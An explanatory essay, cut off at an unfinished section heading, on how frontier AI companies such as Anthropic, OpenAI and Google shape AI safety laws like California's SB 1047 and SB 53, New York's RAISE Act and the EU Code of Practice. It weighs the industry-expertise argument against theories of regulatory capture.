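# How AI companies influence the laws and codes that regulate them

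## The rules, the companies and the ways a company can affect a text

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and official codes that apply to companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models. It mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack without human supervision. California and New York have enacted laws of this kind since 2025, the European Union has published a voluntary code to go with its AI Act, and legislators in other American states have introduced similar bills. The companies these rules cover helped shape them by writing to committee chairs and governors, joining drafting workshops, and backing some bills and opposing others.

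People who follow AI companies' influence on regulation disagree about how to interpret it. Some think lawmakers need technical knowledge that the companies have and few others do. Others think the companies use their access to weaken the rules. Still others suspect that big companies welcome strict rules because smaller rivals will find them harder to comply with. Any of these views could be right about one clause of a law and wrong about the next, so the evidence has to show, for each clause, what a company asked for, when it asked, and how the text read before and after. Even then, a match between a request and the text doesn't prove that the company caused the change, because a university panel or the governor's own staff may have wanted it too.

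### Which companies

Very few companies are at issue. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of five of the world's top AI developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (called xAI in most earlier sources). Its median estimates for the end of 2025 ranged from the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips for OpenAI to about 0.6 million for SpaceXAI.

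SB 53, the California law now in force, binds somewhere between two and eight companies. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is a company that uses, or intends to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. A large frontier developer, which has fuller duties, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers roughly five to eight companies. The same article says that no existing model comes near the computing threshold, which would mean the law binds nobody, but this is probably wrong. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer from 2025, when the bill's revenue threshold was still $100 million, named xAI and OpenAI as the two developers known to meet both tests. Anthropic has since published a framework to comply with the law,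 which it would be unlikely to do if it thought itself exempt.

A wider group of companies has made voluntary promises about the same risks. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published a safety policy, including Amazon, Nvidia, the Korean company Naver and the Emirati company G42.

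The leading companies lobby for different things. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, compares them company by company. Its *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Anthropic's chief executive came to cautiously support SB 1047, California's first attempt at an AI safety law. In 2025 Anthropic also opposed federal preemption, in which a federal law would bar states from making their own rules. OpenAI urged California's governor to harmonise with federal and global frameworks and not to add separate state requirements.

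### What a safety framework contains

Nearly all these rules center on a safety framework, a company's own written plan for testing its models for catastrophic risks and limiting those risks. The term is "safety and security protocol" in SB 1047 and "frontier AI framework" in SB 53. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September.

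Under a typical framework, the company names a capability that would be dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has that capability, the company adds protections before release, such as tighter security to stop thieves copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or holds the model back. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, and conditions for halting development in eight.

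OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, described in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI placed a model at Critical for the first time. It had concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore required stronger safeguards, but OpenAI had said two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

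So OpenAI picks the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, and can change the document. SB 53 adds legal requirements but leaves this arrangement in place. A large frontier developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics listed by the California Legislature, including thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. The law sets no danger thresholds of its own, and the company describes how it "approaches" each topic. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

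There is some disagreement about how useful the frameworks are. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many of their measures are voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

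Companies were writing frameworks before any legislature required one. The California Legislature acknowledged this in the opening findings of SB 53, which say that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison covering events up to June 2026, observes that the heaviest proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A statute can therefore resemble a company's document even if nobody lobbied for the resemblance.

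### The rules in order

| Rule | Place | What happened | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | The legislature passed it in August 2024; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Never became law |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | European Union | Drafting began in September 2024; publication followed in July 2025 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
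| SB 53 | California | Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, introduced it in January 2025; Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | The legislature passed it in June 2025; Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025; amendments followed in March 2026 | Law |
| Bills of 2026 | Illinois (SB 315), Michigan (HB 4668), Massachusetts (S. 2630) | By June 2026 Illinois had approved its bill; the other two were at earlier stages | Mixed |

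In Washington, by contrast, an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light-touch federal law that would override them. Meanwhile, the companies have begun to propose rules themselves. Late in 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei put forward legislative proposals on the pace of frontier development. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders called for common safety standards but did not specify how to enforce them.

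### Where a text changes

A California bill goes through policy committees, an appropriations committee that looks at cost, and a vote of the full house, then through the same stages in the other house. Members can amend it at almost every stage. LegiScan's bill log, *CA SB53* (2025), shows seven rounds of amendment to SB 53 between February and September 2025.

The suspense file is the stage of a bill's path that outsiders see least. According to CalMatters (2025), a news site that covers the state government, a bill that would cost taxpayers at least $50,000 goes onto the file, and twice a year each appropriations committee announces which bills may move on. In the summer of 2024 the committees killed about a third of the 830 bills on it. In April 2025 the Assembly's committee moved 82 bills onto the file in under two minutes. Private conversations with committee staff and members follow,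 above all with the chair, the lobbyist Chris Micheli told the site.

KQED's *Mystery Cloaks Powerful Committees' Final Actions on Bills* describes committees rewriting many bills behind closed doors. SB 1047 came out of the Assembly's appropriations committee with a different text in August 2024, about three weeks after Anthropic sent the chair a list of proposed changes. In a letter to the governor that month, Anthropic (2024) called the result "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

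Two former chairs think the secrecy is exaggerated. Lorena Gonzalez told CalMatters that anyone can read the committee's cost estimates and analyses and weigh in. Mike Gatto, in KQED's *Legislators End Suspense But Still Mystery Moves on Bills*, said that the amendments usually come from proposals in the public hearings. They may well be right about where proposals come from, but a request can be public for weeks without anyone outside learning why the committee accepted it and not another. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether a request caused an amendment or only matched it.

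Floor amendments come later still, when there is little time to read them. California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions About California Bill Amendments* explains that the Assembly's speaker may send a substantially amended bill back to committee. This happened to SB 53, which members amended on the floor on 5 September 2025. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reviewed it on 11 September, and both houses had finished with it by the 13th. The committee's staff analysis listed the latest changes and, separately, the bill's sponsors, supporters (including Anthropic) and opponents.

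A governor's veto can shape the next bill. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 but also commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, and the findings at the head of SB 53 praise the principles in that report. New York's governor has a more direct tool, the chapter amendment, which lets her sign a bill in exchange for changes that the legislature then passes as a separate law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act six months after it passed. According to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, she signed on 19 December with significant changes that aligned the act with California's law.

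The EU Code came about differently, without a parliamentary vote on its wording. The European Commission's page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) describes the procedure. The Commission's AI Office picked independent experts to chair four working groups, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session, and participants could comment on each draft in meetings or in writing within two weeks. Companies that provide general-purpose models took part in this process. The AI Office also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round because, according to the Commission, they are the Code's main addressees. Rightsholders and civil society groups, who also had a stake in the text, took part through the general sessions.

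### How a company states its position

In California, a letter marked "support if amended" means that the writer will support the bill only if the legislature makes the changes the letter lists. "Oppose unless amended" means that the writer opposes the bill as it stands but will drop its opposition if the legislature makes the changes. Anthropic (2024) sent a "support if amended" letter about SB 1047 on 23 July 2024. The company promised to support the bill if the legislature made all of its amendments, but said it "may or may not" do so if lawmakers made only some.

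Conditional letters can also be missing from the official record. In its analyses, the California Senate Human Services Committee lists only letters that clearly support or oppose the current version of a bill, and omits both conditional kinds. SB 53 never went to that committee, and other committees may have different rules, but a committee's list of supporters and opponents is not a reliable record of who asked for what.

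"Technical assistance" is a vaguer term. Its settled meaning, from the federal government, is expert feedback that an agency gives Congress on a draft, without necessarily taking a position on the bill. ACUS, a federal body that advises on administrative procedure, uses it this way in its guidance *Technical Assistance by Federal Agencies in the Legislative Process* (2015). The Niskanen Center, a think tank, adds that congressional staff want a judgement on whether a proposal is practicable, but concedes that officials' views of a bill may colour their feedback. Lobbyists also call their own help with drafts technical assistance. Unlike an agency, a company that would have to obey the rule has revenue at stake.

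### Four kinds of influence

Suppose a bill would make AI developers keep every record of their safety tests for ten years, and a company (this is all invented) wants a shorter period. It has four ways to go about it:

- Supplying facts: it tells committee staff that storing the records of one model costs $2 million a year.
- Asking for a change: it writes to the committee and asks for five years in place of ten.
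- Supplying the wording: it sends the bill's author a replacement clause, and the author pastes it in.
- Applying pressure: it lets the author know that it will pay for advertisements against the bill unless the period comes down.

Supplying facts to legislators is an ordinary part of lawmaking. Legislators regulate hospitals and bridges without being doctors or engineers, so they ask people who know. Others can check the $2 million figure or offer a better one, and the legislature still makes the decision. The weakness is that a company will not volunteer facts that hurt its case. Asking for a change to the text is nearly as uncontroversial, at least when the company does it in a public letter.

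People disagree more about whether companies should supply the wording themselves. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Nonprofits Can Write Legislation* argues that lobbyists were writing bills long before it caused a scandal, and that charities should do the same. A column by a Capitol lobbyist in the California Globe treats helping the legislature's lawyers with drafts as part of a lobbyist's responsibility. Critics object partly because these bills can pass with little scrutiny. In the case that prompted the Nonprofit Quarterly article, a Washington Post reporter conceded that industry drafting is common, but she was struck by how quickly lobbyists got their bill through the House with minimal input from the public or even from members. Whoever writes a clause also settles many small details, such as what counts as a "record", that nobody else may ever think to question.

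A more basic objection to applying pressure is that it can work on a lawmaker who still thinks the company is wrong. Defenders reply that unions, churches and environmental groups also threaten to oppose bills and to spend money at elections, and that it would be strange for a democracy to forbid this. On this argument, the companies differ from these groups mostly in how much they can spend.

In practice, lobbying combines these methods. In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic provided information by reporting its experience of applying its own framework to two product launches. It also listed the changes it wanted, some down to exact figures, and made its support depend on getting them, a mild form of pressure that involved no money or secrecy.

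## The case that lawmakers need the companies' expertise

Anthropic objected that the July 2024 version of SB 1047, a California bill, set standards for a science that had barely begun. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety frameworks that met certain standards, with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have helped define those standards. The state could also have sued a developer over a poor framework before anyone had been hurt, a power known as pre-harm enforcement.

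In its July letter, Anthropic wrote that best practices in AI safety "are the subject of original scientific research". It argued that the new agency would have no firsthand experience building frontier models and might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe, in which case companies would spend money on measures that did nothing. Companies were also still revising their methods, so a detailed law risked "locking the industry in" to poor ones for a long time.

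Anthropic offered its own framework as evidence. The company's leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting it, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic also pointed out that a training run can last several months, so a developer can't fully describe every test it will carry out on the finished model before training begins.

This is thin evidence, though in 2024 hardly anyone outside a few companies could have offered it. Anthropic didn't list the ambiguities, so legislators couldn't tell whether they were serious. After two launches, it also called its framework an effective way to manage risk, but it said in the same letter that current systems were mostly not yet capable of catastrophic harm. The launches could therefore show that the procedure was workable, but hardly that it prevented disasters.

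In an August letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic argued that fast progress in AI makes regulation urgent but also means that nobody yet knows what the regulation should require. It proposed "very adaptable regulation". A law could require a company to have a safety process without specifying its contents, or shape the company's incentives and leave the methods to the company. Anthropic thought detailed rules might suit the industry later, perhaps in as little as two to three years, as they already suit aerospace and cars. In the meantime, it thought AI companies were better placed than most others to find out which practices reduce risk.

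Neither letter asked the state to leave the companies alone. Anthropic said that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks, and it conceded that the immaturity of the science is also a reason to push companies to do the missing research. It wanted companies to face liability after a catastrophe instead of enforcement before any harm, with the quality of their frameworks counting for or against them.

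### The scholarly version

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had made a similar argument a year earlier. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to a note on the first page, not every author or author's employer necessarily endorses every claim. The paper argued that regulators who don't understand a technology will aim at the wrong targets or write rules that backfire, so they have to get information from the companies through compulsory disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Under its proposal, developers would try out safety practices together with academics and civil society. A wider group, including consumer representatives, would turn the practices that worked into standards, which governments could later make binding.

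The same paper warned that this dependence is dangerous because a regulator with too little expertise of its own is easier to capture, meaning that the industry can steer it to serve the industry's interests over the public's. It suggested bringing many interest groups into rulemaking, using independent experts, rotating officials between posts and making former regulators wait before they take jobs with the companies they regulated. It added that regulation can increase the power of established firms even when regulators have enough expertise.

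*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) addresses the narrower question of how specific the law should be. A rule tells a company exactly what to do, such as running a given test by a given protocol. A principle sets an aim, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and companies can game them, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests.

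The five authors, four of them affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and one with the research organisation RAND, assessed how specific the requirements for nine safety practices could be. They thought legislators, regulators and standards bodies were badly placed to fill in the details of safety frameworks, because the relevant expertise "mostly sits inside AI companies". They said much the same about testing for dangerous capabilities, because the techniques needed to bring out a model's full capabilities differ from model to model, and the developer's own staff know which ones work.

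The conclusions for other practices were different. Lawmakers could already be quite specific about what companies must report, because it is clear which kinds of information are useful and the companies have reasons to withhold some of it. National security experts know things about protecting model weights from theft that many in the industry don't. So even on this account, the companies' advantage in expertise is large for some clauses and small for others.

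Schuett and colleagues listed the seven assumptions behind their recommendations. Several support relying on the companies' expertise, including that safety practices are young, that developers are best placed to improve them and that regulators have limited expertise. They also assumed that judging whether a company's practice is good enough is much easier than writing the practice from scratch, but that developers' incentives "are not aligned with the public interest". If any of the seven is wrong, they said, more detailed rules might be better.

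American nuclear regulation shows why it matters whether regulators or companies know more. It began with detailed rules, which regulators later loosened into something closer to principles. Schuett and colleagues point out that the regulators initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology first. With AI, companies developed the technology first.

The researchers, however, recommended considerably stricter oversight than Anthropic requested. Anthropic wanted the state neither to prescribe nor to enforce what a framework contains. Schuett and colleagues wanted close supervision from the start, possibly with regulators permanently based in the developers' offices, and regulators with the power to correct bad practices. They also called for governments to build up their own expertise urgently. Both sides agree that nobody can yet write good detailed rules.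 That is a reason to word the rules broadly, but by itself it doesn't determine how strictly the state should enforce them. Anthropic's case for weaker enforcement also depends on the claim that a regulator would misuse a vague standard, or that liability after the fact would work equally well.

Neither paper measured how much regulators know. Their arguments rest on the assumption that companies have knowledge regulators lack. That is plausible for 2023 and 2024, but universities, government testers and nonprofits have some of that knowledge too.

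### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has continued to make this argument. In *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), it said that rigid government standards would be especially counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. That December, with SB 53 about to take effect, Anthropic asked for a federal law that would not lock in particular technical approaches.

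Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, a private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. One model is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers in this way. The new body could pay market salaries to attract people with AI expertise, and some of its staff could have security clearances. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on the board. At first, auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own published framework. Once the body had approved common technical standards, auditors would check companies against those.

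Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, defended the plan in a podcast interview with the lawyer Kevin Frazier (Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Scaling Laws*). Walker said that there was no consensus yet on what the standards should be, and that a statute can stay fixed for years while models advance every few months. He said the best way to keep up was to bring in people at the cutting edge. Frazier raised the objection that the plan might be another attempt by big technology firms to build a regulatory moat, meaning rules that keep competitors out. Walker agreed that these were the right questions to ask and said that the design should learn from how earlier bodies chose their boards and set their incentives, but he didn't explain how it would avoid creating a moat.

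OpenAI, by contrast, uses the need for expertise mostly to argue about which government should handle frontier safety. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says that frontier AI calls for technical expertise, resources and access "that no state can fully replicate". The company would put that expertise in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), also from OpenAI, proposes making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. This position fits OpenAI's earlier request that California not add requirements of its own.

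On 9 September 2026, Lehane wrote for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that no company, industry or government could meet the challenge alone, and promised support for state bills until Congress acts. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that he asked for binding national regulation, based on what models can do, that "can evolve as the technology does". Anthropic had also emphasized adaptability in 2024, but OpenAI went further by asking for mandatory rules.

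### From knowing the models to setting the rules

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rule that rests on a mistake about how models behave, or about which safety measures work, will be useless or harmful.
2. Which measures work is still a research question, and the answers change quickly.
3. The people who know most about it are the ones who build and test the models, and some of what they know is confidential.
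4. Legislators and agencies can't yet acquire this knowledge fast enough on their own.
5. So lawmakers should consult the companies, and change a draft where the companies show that it would not work.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true of some subjects but not others, as the comparison of nine practices showed, and the fourth depends on how much governments spend and whom they can hire. Even if all four are true, they support consulting the companies about what would work, but give no reason to defer to a company on how strictly the law should bind it. In practice, a company's request often combines advice about what would work with a position on how strict the law should be.

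Anthropic wanted 15 days rather than 72 hours to report a safety incident. The company knows better than a committee does how long its engineers need to work out what went wrong, and how much an early report would distract them. But it has no special skill at judging whether an early warning to the state is worth that distraction, and it is the party the shorter deadline would burden. On larger questions, such as whether the state should be able to sue before any harm occurs, a company can similarly move from a fact about immature science to a preference about its own legal exposure.

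AI companies can influence a law before anyone discusses its clauses. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI governance plan draws the boundaries of what counts as harm* observed that Google, in its proposal, was also helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Google proposes a new regulator only for national security and public safety risks from the most advanced models, and says that widely used applications such as chatbots need no new regulatory regime. Technical knowledge may help in drawing that line, but many people who know nothing about model training have a legitimate view on where it should go.

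Defenders reasonably reply that the companies only make requests and legislators decide. The letters about SB 1047 are public, so opponents can answer them, and according to Anthropic, the committee adopted many of the company's amendments and rejected many others. OpenAI accepts the principle too, writing in *Keeping America out in front on AI* that the most advanced models "should not simply be governed by the companies that build them". Schuett and colleagues' point about judging and writing also helps the defenders, because a legislator who couldn't have drafted a clause may still be able to tell whether it is any good.

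The reply is weaker where legislators cannot independently check the technical claim behind a request. It also covers only what happens in public. Under Google's plan, industry representatives would sit on the board that sets the standards, and final audit reports would go to that body in confidence, so the public would have to rely on the independent directors and the supervising agency. Lawmakers can use the companies' knowledge without taking their word for it by demanding evidence, which is roughly what "trust but verify" means in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

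### What to expect if the view is right

If companies mainly supply knowledge, the changes that follow their requests should make a rule more workable without weakening its protection. For example, a committee might drop a demand for test details nobody can know in advance but keep the duty to test and publish the results. If the duty disappears, or stays on paper while nobody can enforce it, expertise is a poor explanation for the change. Companies that mainly supply knowledge would also sometimes point out that a draft is too weak. Anthropic did something like this in August 2024, when it warned Newsom that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval.

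Companies that know similar things should ask for similar technical fixes. But they have asked for different things on the large questions, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on state rules in 2025. Both companies train frontier models, so the difference probably comes from their interests or political judgement rather than from what they know about AI.

The view also implies that companies should accept more specific rules as the science matures. Anthropic's August 2024 estimate of two to three years puts the earliest date in August 2026. Google's plan moves from checking procedures to checking against technical standards, though without a date, and OpenAI now wants binding requirements. Yet in July 2026 Walker was still saying that the field had no agreed standards. He may have been right, but the companies do much of the research that would settle them, and a company that prefers flexible rules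 has little reason to announce that the research is finished.

Some changes will be hard to classify even with the full text of the request and of the clause before and after the change. Removing enforcement before harm occurs protects companies from penalties under a standard that may turn out to be mistaken, but it also protects a careless company from any penalty until something goes badly wrong. Calling this a technical correction assumes that liability after a disaster would make companies as careful as supervision before it, and experience with two product launches isn't enough to show whether that is true.

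## The case that the companies write rules for themselves

Critics often call the problem capture, but they use the word for two opposite complaints. Some say that AI companies dilute the rules by getting clauses removed from bills or by persuading legislators that no law is needed. Others say that the richest AI companies want heavy rules as a barrier to entry, because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Both complaints could be true of different companies or different clauses, but evidence for one is often evidence against the other. For example, a company that lobbied to remove a testing duty from a bill wasn't counting on that duty to keep rivals out.

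### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

The economist George Stigler published "The Theory of Economic Regulation" in 1971. People now cite the article for the idea of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. In their summary, Stigler argued that firms acquire regulation from the government, as they would any other product, to serve their own interests and keep out potential competitors. He rejected the view that governments regulate only to correct failing markets. One of his test cases was the weight limits American states set for trucks in the 1930s, which railways wanted low and farmers wanted high.

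Small groups organise more easily than large ones. According to ProMarket (2021), the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler took this idea from the economist Mancur Olson to explain why producers usually win even though consumers outnumber them. A rule that adds a few dollars to everybody's bills may be worth millions to each of a handful of firms, so the firms hire lobbyists and pay for campaigns while hardly any customers notice. Frontier AI seems to fit this pattern well, because SB 53 binds very few companies and a catastrophe could hurt nearly everyone.

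Stigler concluded that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which operates "primarily for its benefit". Another ProMarket essay, written fifty years after his article, lists this sentence first among the article's weaknesses because it overclaims. The sentence also doesn't help much in judging a single clause, because if industries nearly always get what they want, any rule that a firm likes will look like capture.

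*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter standard. It defines capture as regulation that industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steers away from the public interest and towards its own. Carpenter's chapter on detecting capture turns this into a test for anyone who alleges it. The accuser must say what the public interest required, clearly enough that others can dispute it, and show that the policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also provide evidence that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

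Anthropic asked in a letter for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a statute says 15 days, the match alone doesn't show that the company wrote the rule for itself. A critic would still have to argue that 72 hours would have protected the public better, and rule out that the officials who receive the reports also preferred 15 days.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where industry has reduced a rule's benefits but the rule is still better than nothing. Most complaints about diluted AI safety laws, if they are right, describe weak capture, so someone can make them and still be glad that the law passed.

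The public interest is the hardest part to define. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) and heard 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and no other goal in more than seven. The laws at issue here mostly have the narrower goal of reducing catastrophic risk, but people who share that goal still disagree about how much cost and delay it justifies.

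### The charge that companies weaken the rules

Wei and colleagues asked which outcomes would amount to capture in American AI policy, and how companies were trying to achieve them. One of the researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The anonymous interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, four of them in Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

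Most interviewees worried that industry would get weak regulation, or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and rules that would bind the businesses using a model but not the company that built it. In 15 interviews, they named agenda-setting as an important way to influence policy, which means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider. Thirteen named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and ten named influence through academia, for example by funding research. Nine pointed to companies' control over information about their own systems. Only four thought donations and gifts were important at the time.

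One of the two staffers said that companies like to argue "in the technical weeds", and compared debating them there to disputing the military's statistics with the military. This complicates the argument that lawmakers should turn to the companies for expertise. A legislator may learn a lot from a company's engineers and still lose the debate, because the company chose the subject and holds the data.

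The study has some limits as evidence. The interviewer showed interviewees a table of methods before they said which ones mattered, so the counts partly reflect what was on the list. The sample wasn't random, and nobody from the companies took part to give their side. The interviews also took place before the companies sent their letters on SB 1047. Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, and the researchers warned readers against concluding that it had. The study does show what well-placed people feared in early 2024 and how they expected it to happen.

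Agenda-setting is hard to observe because much of it happens in private, but congressional hearings leave transcripts. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped the statements into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies must lead it to protect American values. She argues that these beliefs made strict regulation seem pointless or unpatriotic.

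Her best example is about AI's benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the first hearing that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the second hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification. He also dismissed some experts' call for a pause in AI development, saying a pause wasn't going to happen.

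The evidence that senators got these beliefs from industry is weaker than this suggests. Leach pairs a remark by Nvidia's chief scientist, that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the Nvidia witness at the third, so the senator can't have picked it up from that testimony. The largest claim about benefits, a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Leach also counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, but her appendix lists 21 witnesses, some of them critics who had left AI companies. Senators and executives often talked about AI in the same way, but both could have got this from the news.

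*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety research itself can influence the law. It adapts the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding existing law and changing future law. For Wu, changing future law mainly meant lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that tests for dangerous capabilities can also do it. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but also as a young science that needs more research before governments can rely on it. The first claim makes a company's voluntary commitments look sufficient, and the second gives lawmakers a reason to wait. Industry grants to academics and industry support for government testing institutes make the tests more respectable. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing left to burn.

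Yew and Judge are careful not to say that the tests don't work or that the companies are insincere. The two claims about testing are also compatible, since a test can be the best one available and still be immature. Their example from Anthropic is mixed evidence. They quote Dario Amodei's August 2024 letter on SB 1047, which gave the young state of the science as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". But the letter cautiously favoured the bill, which would have been binding. Amodei was arguing about the form of regulation, and Yew and Judge have better evidence that companies prefer flexible rules than that they prefer voluntary ones.

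Their analysis does contain one match between a request and a law. In its response to an early draft of the EU's AI Act, Google asked for a clear statement that open-source software was out of scope. The final act went part of the way, exempting systems released under free and open-source licences, except for high-risk systems and certain other uses. But open-source developers with no connection to Google had their own reasons to want the exemption, so the match meets Carpenter's standard only if someone can show that Google's request made a difference.

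*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader accusation. It identifies 27 patterns of what it calls corporate capture, methods that companies use to influence policy and control the narrative, in news articles about large global AI events. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* compares these methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The comparison is a good reason to watch for the same methods in AI policy, but it doesn't establish that they changed a law, because a news report of a lobbying technique is little evidence that it worked.

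### A law that enforces the company's own plan

One version of the dilution charge rests on how these laws work, so it needs no evidence about lobbying. SB 53 requires a company to comply with a safety framework, but the company writes that framework and can revise it as long as it explains why. It is as if the state let drivers set and change their own speed limits, and fined them for breaking those limits.

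In an interview with Wei and colleagues, a former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to codify what it already does, because it then avoids spending more on compliance while its competitors have to catch up.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a company can use its power to revise its own rules. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on "Frontier Safety Roadmaps" and "Risk Reports", which give outsiders more information about the company's plans and the risks it sees but don't stop a training run. Anthropic may have been right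 that pausing alone would achieve little while others carried on, but it made the decision itself, without a vote by any legislator or regulator.

SB 53 partly answers this criticism by requiring companies to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. Before the law, a company in California could have abandoned its framework without telling anyone. Under SB 53, a company has to follow its current framework until it changes it, and California's attorney general can seek penalties if it doesn't. Journalists, rivals and legislators can read the justification for a change and respond, and legislators might write a minimum standard into the next law.

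But the law sets no standard that the justification has to meet, so a company could presumably just say that its competitors are not pausing. The rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy may not have triggered the duty to give one, because Anthropic had published a separate compliance document for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the older policy as a voluntary one. A company therefore has a good deal of choice about which of its promises carry legal force, and if breaking a promise can lead to a penalty, it has a reason to promise less.

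Companies need room to revise their plans while the science is changing, but lawmakers could still limit those revisions, for example by setting a minimum standard that every revision must meet or by requiring an outside body to approve any change that weakens a plan. Setting the minimum for a biological weapons test takes expert knowledge, but whether a company may drop a promise because its rivals made none is mostly a political question.

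It is hard to say whether a self-written duty amounts to capture, because the answer depends a lot on what the law is compared with. SB 53 looks like a gain for the public compared with having no law, but it looks diluted compared with SB 1047, which would have let the state judge whether a company's plan was good enough. Neither comparison settles what the public interest required, which anyone alleging capture has to establish first.

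### The charge that leading companies want heavy rules

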